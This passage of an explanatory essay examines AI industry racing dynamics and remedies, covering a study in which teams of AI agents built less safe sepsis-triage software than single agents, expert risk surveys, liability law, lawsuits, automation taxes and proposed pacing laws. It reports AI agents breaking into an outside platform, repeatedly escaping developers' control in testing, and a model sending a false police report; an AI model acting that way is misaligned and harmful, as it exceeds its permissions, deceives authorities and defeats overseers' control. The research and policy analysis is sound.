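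Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same effect in AI agents. They asked either a single agent or a team of nine agents (one project manager and eight coders) to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients, the minimum needed to meet the first target, would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The program could not meet both targets, so the agents had to decide how far to put safety before cost.

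Teams chose less safety than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases their programs caught was 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, about 35 points lower with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 to 5 points lower with two less capable models.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did each of these less often. Many kept to their own module, which is usually sensible, since an agent that changes other people's work without permission can also cause damage. The table compares other arrangements with the ordinary team, averaged across five models. The last column shows how much of the difference remains after adjusting for testing, noticing the harm, and attempted fixes.

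| Arrangement | Additional share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13, not statistically significant | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the coders, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. A lead alone had uneven results with two of the models, and only the lead and the specification together worked reliably. The specification seems to have worked differently from the lead, by making each coder more cautious. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close it either, and was less effective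 than giving one agent that responsibility and the power to act on it.

The adjustment suggests that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap but can't prove it, because the researchers did not vary testing and fixing directly. The explanation also worked less well on a second task, a program that recommends news articles. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, and the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the difference only with Opus 4.7. All the models tested were Anthropic's.

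The remedy is also limited for competing companies. The agents shared one goal and had a manager who could appoint a safety lead. Companies in an AI industry or a town full of call centres are rivals with conflicting interests, and none of them can authorise one company to change the others' work.

### Responsibility for changing the structure

Most ideas of responsibility are about who did wrong. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought this left out harms that come from many people following accepted rules. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she described Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat when a developer converts the building. Sandy can't find another flat she can afford near her job, and faces homelessness. Landlords, estate agents and employers have all treated her lawfully, and some have been kind.

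Young argued that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, even if they aren't to blame for it. This responsibility concerns what people do next, and they can meet it only by acting together. She thought that people who break rules should still be blamed. How much a person should do depends on their power over the structure, how much they benefit from it, how much they would gain from changing it and how well they can organise with others. In the call-centre town, the people who share this responsibility would include the companies, their customers, the government and the workers themselves.

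Young's account applies only if the structure is unjust, and a fall in employment alone doesn't show that it is. She considers Sandy's case unjust because the housing market leaves people in Sandy's position constantly vulnerable to homelessness. In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objected that if people have a responsibility to act and do nothing for years, it is hard to see why they should never be to blame. Her objection seems right for a developer that has known about a dangerous race for years and done nothing to make an agreement easier.

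#### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks and say who should deal with them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

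Competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

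The estimate fell to 7 percent in a scenario where organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell only from 21 percent to 12 percent. The experts may think races are easier to deal with. But the scenario assumes that companies and governments make the effort, which competition may prevent.

The experts rated users and the wider public as most vulnerable. They put most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, and rated the public's responsibility at only 2 or 3 out of 5 for most risks. One expert said that people affected by AI "lack both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks. Young would agree that these people have less power, but she thought victims should share the responsibility because they have the most interest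 in change.

Like Askell and colleagues, Saeri and colleagues point out that binding standards and liability give companies in older industries, such as aircraft and drug makers, a reason to protect the public. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, describes comparable mechanisms for AI as "nascent or absent". The team also warns of an "accountability sink", in which so many parties share responsibility that nobody ends up responsible.

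These ratings are informed opinion. Specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and those most worried about AI may have been the most likely to take part. The responsibility rating also combined who ought to act, who has the skills and resources to do so, and who contributes to the harm. The study included no question about whose action would be decisive, so it doesn't show whether one developer's restraint would make a difference.

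### Why liability law struggles

Someone who sues for negligence normally has to show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to do so, and caused the damage as a result. Courts usually decide causation by asking whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's failure, and each of the 21 call centres can argue that it would have.

Courts have made exceptions to the rule that plaintiffs must show who caused their injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the daughters of women who had taken the drug DES during pregnancy sued its makers over cancers and other injuries, but could not show which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed them to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, with each paying a share of the damages equal to its share of the market.

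That solution would not help the shopkeepers. The drug companies had all sold the same allegedly defective product, whereas a call centre that gives proper notice may not have broken any duty. Courts are also reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses that spread from one business to another, because almost any business decision causes some.

Climate change is a closer comparison. In 2008 the Alaskan village of Kivalina sued about two dozen oil and energy companies for the cost of moving, because melting sea ice had left it exposed to storms. A judge dismissed the case, partly because the village could not trace its losses to those companies' emissions. An appeals court upheld the dismissal, ruling that Congress had left the matter to environmental regulators.

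Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most $1 trillion. Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for its share sale in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### The lawsuit against five AI companies

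On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on a California law against unfair business practices. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters report, the nonprofits also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the health or comfort of the public.

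According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned article, the complaint calls five practices unlawful:

- having AI systems improve themselves
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developers may lose control of.

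As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the case and none of the companies had filed a response.

The suit avoids some of the difficulties of diffuse harm. The plaintiffs want a court order, not compensation, so nobody has to divide the damage among the five companies. They must still show that they lost money or property themselves, and they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Suing all five also weakens the "no difference" excuse, since an order against all of them would not put one at a disadvantage to the other four, although developers in China and elsewhere could still go ahead.

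The plaintiffs' harder task is to connect past incidents with the future catastrophe they want to prevent. The complaint describes OpenAI's agents breaking into an outside platform in July, and an Anthropic model sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. One company was responsible for each incident and could have prevented it, so the incidents do not meet DeepMind's test for a structural risk. They may justify an order to secure test environments, but an order to stop developing new models would require evidence about where the whole industry is heading. A judge may also decide, as in the Kivalina case, that this is a question for Congress.

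The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the state's own suit against OpenAI in mid-November. The suit makes the simpler kind of claim, with one main defendant and a focus on the July attack and similar incidents. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is true, the company will have difficulty arguing that nobody could have expected another escape.

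Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI alone from developing new models without outside oversight, a request that was still pending in mid-November. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and used the collective action argument as a defence, saying it wanted policies that apply "to the entire AI industry – not just one company". Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California, by contrast, have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down.

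### Whether structure is an excuse

The nonprofits object in their complaint that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". Many critics of AI companies share the worry that blaming competition allows executives who understand the danger and profit from the race to present themselves as its victims.

Competitive pressure makes some choices harder, but it seldom leaves a company with only one. OpenAI paused part of its training after its models attacked other companies, and Anthropic held back a model for about two months, although both had strong rivals. The companies' warnings also weaken any claim that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. But companies that expect their warnings to be used against them in court may stop publishing what they know about their own risks.

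One person's blame for a harm also doesn't reduce another's. If two people push a car off a cliff, and both were needed, neither is only half responsible. Competition can therefore explain why five companies take the same risk without excusing any of them. But replacing one company's chief executive would do little if the successor faced the same investors and rivals, which is why Krueger wanted to keep describing the problem in terms of structure.

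A company that wants to slow down but can't do so alone should support a rule that also binds its rivals, and let outsiders check its own conduct. Doing both would help show that it is sincere when it blames competition. A company that says it is trapped in a race while lobbying against any such rule is helping to keep the race going, and is to blame for that whatever its rivals do.

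## Ways to change the incentives

A rule that binds every company helps only if it changes the choice that causes the harm. Employers who automate too much, employers who train too few beginners and developers who cut safety work respond to different rewards, so a measure that works on one group may not change what the others do.

### A tax on automation

In the example with seven employers, each automates 65 percent of its tasks, although 35 percent would be best for the seven together. Economists' standard remedy, which the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, is to charge people for the costs they impose on others. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), which introduced the lost-sales model, works out how large the charge should be.

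Each automated task reduces the employers' combined sales by *ℓ*. The employer that automates it already bears *ℓ*/*N*, so the tax has to cover the rest:

*τ* = *ℓ* − *ℓ*/*N* = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*).

An employer that pays this tax stops automating when *s* − *τ* = *ka* + *ℓ*/*N*. Substituting for *τ* gives *a* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*, the level the employers would choose together. In the example, *ℓ* is 0.35 and *N* is 7, so the tax is 0.30 per task. It lowers the saving from each automated task from 0.70 to 0.40, and each employer stops at 35 percent.

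Whether employers would want this tax depends on who gets the money. If a task costs one dollar in wages, the tax raises $105 from each employer per 1,000 tasks. Without the tax, automation raises each employer's profit by $16. With it, profit rises by $61 before tax but falls by $44 after tax. If the government returns the money to employers, for instance as an equal payment to each, they keep the $61 gain, but the displaced workers get nothing. If the government gives the money to displaced workers, they spend half of it on the employers' product, and each employer gains about $9. That is still less than $16, so employers would have a reason to oppose the tax even though it is meant to solve their own problem.

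Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also suggest spending the tax revenue on retraining. If this raised the income replacement rate from 30 to 65 percent, each automated task would cost half as much in lost sales, and the tax could fall to 0.15. The tax might therefore shrink over time, but only if retraining works, and government retraining programmes have a mixed record.

The formula also gives the tax that maximizes only the employers' joint profit. In the example, a displaced worker recovers 0.30 of lost income. If that income comes from a productive new job, the worker produces 0.30 elsewhere, which equals the cost of the AI and leaves nothing to cover the cost of integrating it. The best level of automation for employers, workers and customers together would then be zero, which would require a tax of 0.65. If displaced workers were as productive in their new jobs as in their old ones, the right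 tax would be zero. The right tax therefore depends above all on what people do after they lose their jobs.

### Why other measures miss the decision

A basic income paid to everyone out of general revenue would not remove the incentive to automate. Suppose it adds $50 to each employer's sales per 1,000 tasks. An employer gets the $50 however much it automates, so when the other six automate 65 percent of their tasks, it still earns $45 more by doing the same than by stopping at 35 percent. A tax on profits would not remove the incentive either. At a rate of 20 percent, the employer keeps $36 of that $45, so it still earns more by automating more.

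The table shows what each measure does in the example. The last column leaves out the taxes and subsidies themselves.

| Measure | Share each employer automates | Best for the employers together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |
| Basic income from general revenue | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises income replacement to 65% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
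| Workers own half of each company | 64% | 35% |
| Workers own all of each company | 61% | 35% |

Retraining halves the gap by making automation less harmful, not by reducing the amount of automation. Worker ownership helps because workers spend part of the profits on the employers' product. But most of what one employer's workers spend goes to other employers. An employer would get back only about seven cents in sales for every dollar of profit it shared, so none would share voluntarily.

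Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation removes the whole problem. They find that severance pay narrows the gap without closing it, but they measure that gap against the level of automation employers would choose together if they all had to pay severance, which is lower than the original 35 percent. Measured against the original 35 percent, legally requiring employers to pay displaced workers about 0.32 per automated task would work as well as the tax. Like the tax, this requirement would make each further task more expensive to automate, and it would also compensate the people who lose their jobs.

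The result for basic income also depends on how the government pays for it, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say it does not apply to every design. A basic income funded by a tax on automation would reduce automation. If the money came from a charge of 0.10 on every task that people do, employers would save more by replacing them and would automate 75 percent of tasks. Payments that go only to people without work raise the income replacement rate and act like wage insurance. The plain version leaves automation unchanged but still protects people who lose their jobs, which is why many of its supporters want it.

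#### Measuring automation and moving abroad

A tax on automated tasks requires someone to count them. That is possible when a bank replaces 200 clerks, but a new company that never employed clerks has no replaced workers to count. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that rivals never see. It could also tax something easier to measure, such as the amount of AI a company uses, but that would penalise AI that helps a nurse as much as AI that replaces one.

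The tax does not have to be exact to help. A tax of 0.15, half the right size, would bring automation down to 50 percent and remove three quarters of the employers' loss, because the tasks furthest above the best level do the most harm. But a tax of 0.60, twice the right size, would push automation as far below the best level as it is now above it, and employers would lose as much as they do now.

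Competition from abroad is harder to deal with. Suppose the tax applies to only three of the seven employers, and the government returns the money to them. Each makes $1 instead of the $16 it would make without any tax, while each of the four untaxed employers makes $61. The taxed employers make more than they would without any tax only if it covers at least five of the seven. A government could also tax imported services, but it would need to know how much of its work a foreign call centre gives to AI.

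### Smaller taxes for other reasons

A tax of 0.30 on AI that costs 0.30 is a tax of 100 percent. Economists who study robot taxes usually recommend much less. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculate that a tax of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value would suit the United States.

Costinot and Werning also have a different reason for the tax, which is to reduce inequality. Their model has no lost sales. Robots lower some workers' wages, and an income tax can't fully make up for this because it treats a factory worker and an office worker with the same income alike. A small tax on robots raises the factory worker's wage directly, but it also makes production more expensive, so a large one would do more harm than good.

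In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles argue for a temporary tax on robots. People who have spent twenty years in routine work can't easily change occupation, but young people can choose one that robots are unlikely to take over. The tax protects the older group and should fall to zero once they retire. This argument may be weaker for AI if nobody starting out can tell which occupations are safe.

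The tax in the seven-employer example also shrinks if workers spend 1 percent of their income on their own industry's product instead of half. It falls to 0.006, or 2 percent of what the AI costs. This is within Costinot and Werning's range, but only by coincidence. A tax on every industry at once could be higher, since it would also cover the sales that industries lose because of one another. But a government with a central bank that can keep people employed would have less lost spending to correct.

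### Paying employers to keep and train people

Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies, or equivalent cuts in taxes on labour, to support a central bank during rapid automation. Suppose labour has to become 10 percent cheaper for firms to keep everyone employed in the early years. Since employers rarely cut pay, prices would have to rise by about 11 percent without a subsidy. If the government pays a tenth of every wage, firms get cheaper labour without a rise in prices, and workers keep their purchasing power and go on spending.

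A subsidy for tasks that people do acts on the shortage of spending and jobs. It wouldn't slow automation in Fornaro and Wolf's model, where firms always automate every task they can, but it would in the lost-sales model. There, a subsidy of 0.30 per task reduces the saving from AI by as much as the tax does, so employers again stop automating at 35 percent.

A subsidy is easier to administer than the tax, because payroll records already show whom a company employs and nobody has to define automation. A company would also lose the subsidy if it moved abroad. But the tax raises $105 per 1,000 tasks, while the subsidy costs $195, mostly because it also pays for tasks that people would have kept anyway. The government spends 65 cents, or 65 percent of the wage, for each task the subsidy saves from automation.

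#### Sharing the cost of training

Neither measure does much to help an employer that trains a beginner and then loses the worker to a rival. A training levy addresses this problem directly by requiring all employers to pay into a fund that gives money to those that train beginners.

In the earlier example, an employer that spent a net $80,000 on training a beginner could expect only $50,000 back. Suppose both employers must now pay $40,000 into a fund, which pays $40,000 to each employer that trains a beginner:

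| | B trains | B does not train |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains** | $20,000, $20,000 | −$30,000, $10,000 |
| **A does not train** | $10,000, −$30,000 | −$40,000, −$40,000 |

With the levy, each employer is $10,000 better off training, whatever the other does. The levy costs neither of them anything if both train, and it works without a tax on AI. It can't help if AI makes training unprofitable even for the two employers together.

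The effect of a training levy depends heavily on its rules. Since 2017, large employers in the United Kingdom have paid an apprenticeship levy of 0.5 percent of their wage bill above an allowance. In England, the number of people starting apprenticeships fell from about 495,000 in the 2016/17 academic year to about 376,000 the following year. Employers could spend the money on courses for existing staff but not on apprentices' wages, which are often the larger cost. New rules on the length and content of training also contributed to the fall. In Germany's construction industry, by contrast, firms pay into a common fund that refunds part of apprentices' pay to the firms that train them. A levy meant to protect entry-level jobs from AI would also need to cover part of beginners' wages.

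### A law for AI developers

On 30 November 2026 the head of Anthropic published an outline for a law on the most advanced AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to slow down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details of the five proposals, which act on different parts of the race:

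| Proposal | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents | Officials learn of dangers sooner | Nobody has to slow down |
| The government or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block their training, internal use or release | Cutting tests short no longer gets a model out sooner | Tests may miss the danger |
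| Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees | Companies find it harder to race in secret | Evaluators can report a problem but not stop it |
| A much more capable model must wait before it helps to improve later ones | Automated research brings a smaller head start | Companies can still add computing power and staff |
| The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Racing itself pays less | Someone has to measure the advance |

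*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) says the wait might be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait and put off training its next model from November to January. If a developer finishes a model every 73 days, as Anthropic once did, a new model could still help with most of the work on its successor after a 14-day wait. After 90 days, the successor would already be finished, so each model could help only with the one after that.

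Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a different proposal on the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Developers would set their own pace until they neared a threshold, where the leader would have to stop while others caught up.

A law has an advantage over a promise from developers because it works whether they face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei argues that companies can't regulate themselves because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

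No such law exists yet. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen say it has brought no real enforcement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor quoted by Stanton, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass.

### What inspectors would have to find out

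A limit on the pace of AI development, whether set by law or by agreement, requires someone to check compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called placing evaluators inside the companies the key step for verification, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, so inspectors would have to see the models that a company uses only internally. For Amodei's waiting period, they would also need records of which models were used on which research projects. They would have to be sure they had seen every large training run, including those on rented computers. And they would have to learn all this before a cheating company gained a useful lead.

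Inspectors can also report cheating that didn't happen. Suppose a developer cheats in one quarter out of twenty. Inspectors catch cheating 90 percent of the time, but they also report it in 5 percent of honest quarters. Only about half of their reports would be correct. If rivals responded to any report by racing forever, a false alarm would probably end the agreement before long. It would be safer to respond to a first report with a second inspection, followed by a small penalty.

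Employee-like access also exposes a developer's valuable secrets to inspectors. A developer will resist granting it if it fears that an evaluator will take its methods to another company. Permanent staff who owe a duty of confidentiality to a public body could reduce this fear. Unlike today's testers, they also wouldn't have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access.

### What rivals may agree on

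In most countries, competing companies may not agree to produce less. The antitrust suit that AI users filed in California on 18 September tests whether this ban covers an agreement to slow down AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and say such an agreement would give them less for their money. They object only to companies agreeing to slow down, not to one company doing so by itself.

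The case also shows how hard it is for companies even to discuss the problem. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint is built from the companies' public statements and even cites the July statement in which AI employees asked the government for help with pacing. Companies in a coordination problem learn from such statements that the others would hold back too, so the threat of a lawsuit can keep them from solving it.

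AI developers who agreed to slow down for safety's sake could have trouble defending the agreement under American antitrust law, because their argument would be similar to one the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. An engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court ruled that a group of competitors may not decide that competition itself is bad for the public.

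Most of the antitrust experts whose views are collected in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI companies. Many instead wanted guidance from the authorities, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for rules that harm competition. Another preferred binding regulation, arguing that the developers had shown that their own incentives don't protect the public.

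Companies can probably share test methods and incident reports with little legal risk, but a joint limit on speed or release dates is very risky legally. Amodei's September plan needed the government's permission for such coordination. The law he proposed in November avoids most of this risk because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with one another.

### Insuring one another

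Developers could also agree to pay for one another's accidents. Suppose a shortcut saves a developer 3 but makes an accident costing 100 more likely by 4 percentage points. The expected damage is 4, which is more than the shortcut saves. But a developer that would go bankrupt after paying 50 expects to lose only 2, so it takes the shortcut.

If five such developers form a mutual insurance fund and each promises up to 50, they can pay for the whole accident. Victims benefit, but if members simply divide the bill equally, the incentive to avoid the shortcut weakens, because a developer that takes it now expects to lose only 0.8. The five together expect to lose 4, which could restore the incentive by giving them good reason to inspect one another and to charge the careless member an extra 4, or to forbid the shortcut.

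A mutual fund therefore works only with inspections and with premiums based on the results. It is best suited to accidents that are expensive but survivable, such as an escaped agent that damages other companies' computers. Its payouts can't compensate anyone for human extinction, and an accident that destroys the fund can't affect later premiums.

Developers could also take a share of one another's profits, which would insure each of them against losing the race. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer risks when they mind a rival's success less. But companies with a stake in one another's profits also have less reason to compete on price, so antitrust authorities would be suspicious of such a plan.

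### Objections to slowing developers by law

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that the rules impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb and small ones can't. A compliance department that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1 percent of annual revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20 percent at one that brings in $100 million.

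This is a strong objection to rules for every model but a weaker one to Amodei's, which are meant for frontier models. A company with the money to train a frontier model can also pay to test it. A law could exempt the small custom models that Sacks mentions, which businesses build for themselves. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. An exemption would protect small companies but would not address that risk.

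Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is suspicious of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thinks they want barriers that would protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration took a similar view, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics fear that a slowdown would strengthen the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*).

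A speed limit's effect on competition depends on which companies it binds. A limit on the most capable models holds back the leaders and lets others catch up, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern. A limit on everyone's speed preserves the existing order, and a licence that only established companies can get makes that order permanent. Anthropic has an interest in the second and third kinds, so legislators would do well to adopt Amodei's idea of a speed limit but have someone outside the company work out the details.

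Amodei's point about defection also applies to developers in China, whom an American law can't bind. He proposes to keep China behind by restricting its access to chips and data centres and by protecting American companies' secrets. If these controls work, they could give the United States more time. But they also give China a reason to doubt that the United States wants to cooperate, and since the length of the head start is unknown, legislators have little basis for judging how much they can safely slow their own companies.

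### Two industries that tried to police themselves

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American electricity companies realised that another accident at any one company could shut down all their reactors. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades every plant. The companies' chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and their mutual insurer uses the grades in setting premiums. By law, all operators must also contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its own insurance covers. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from an average of about seven per plant in 1980 to about one a year in the early 1990s. Stricter government regulation over the same period accounts for part of this drop.

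The chemical industry had a similar shock in 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main American trade association introduced a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to sign up to principles of safety and environmental protection. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the pollution of members and non-members. Members did not improve faster, and some evidence suggests they improved more slowly. At the time, the programme required no outside inspections and did not punish members who ignored the principles, so a careless company could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for improvements.

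The voluntary accord that AI developers signed at the White House has more in common with Responsible Care. Inspectors inside the companies and a common insurance fund would bring it closer to the nuclear model, but AI developers would still compete for customers. Most American electricity companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so a company that told the others about a safety problem, or shut down a reactor to fix it, did not lose customers to them. Because AI developers would lose customers, they probably need more support from the law than the nuclear companies, which already had a regulator that could close their plants.

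### What users can manage for themselves

People who share a resource can sometimes look after it without a government or a private owner. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how they do it in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In one of her cases, about a hundred fishers in Alanya, Turkey, used to fight over the best fishing spots. In the 1970s they began to draw lots each September for a starting place and then move one place along every day. Everyone gets the best spot in turn, and whoever is entitled to it that day keeps others out.

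Ostrom found eight conditions that most long-lasting arrangements met. Developers meet some of them, and AI users around the world meet hardly any:

| Condition | Alanya's fishers | AI developers | AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who takes part | A yearly list | Few companies, but some abroad and new ones may enter | Anyone can join |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Good and bad spots rotate | Small companies say the costs are unfair | Needs differ too much for one rule |
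| Those who follow the rules can change them | Yes | Yes, but the public also bears the risk | No |
| Reliable monitoring | The fishers themselves | Weak for internal models | Chats are private |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Pressure from neighbours | None agreed | Only within schools or websites |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | The local coffeehouse | Slow and costly courts | None |
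| Government lets the group organise | Yes | Antitrust law stands in the way | Mostly |
| Small groups linked in larger ones | Not needed | No international body | No |

New laws could most easily provide developers with clear rules on membership, monitoring and the right to organise. Small first penalties suit developers less well. They work in a fishery because one instance of overfishing does little damage, whereas a developer's first serious breach could be catastrophic, and heavier penalties for later breaches would come too late.

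A small group of users can still meet most of the conditions. Thirty students and their teacher can decide which essays to write without AI and watch one another write them in class. This would remove the pressure to use AI to keep up with classmates. It won't help a student who competes with people at other schools for a university place, because those schools may allow AI.

At a larger scale, someone has to change what each user gains. In the Stack Overflow example, asking in public cost a programmer $40 and saved later readers $100. Paying the programmer any amount between those two figures would make everyone better off. AI companies are the obvious ones to do this, since they need new answers to train their models. There are only a few large AI companies, so each would get back a fair amount of what it spent, though each would still prefer the others to pay.

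Job sites can also replace signals that AI has made worthless. If everyone can write a perfect application in a minute, a site can let each person mark only two applications a month as favourites. AI can't produce more of these marks, so an employer who receives one knows that the applicant chose not to use it elsewhere. The American Economic Association has used this method in its job market for new economists since 2006. The marks show who is interested in a job but not who would do it well, so employers would still need a short test to find the able programmers who lost most in Galdin and Silbert's simulation.
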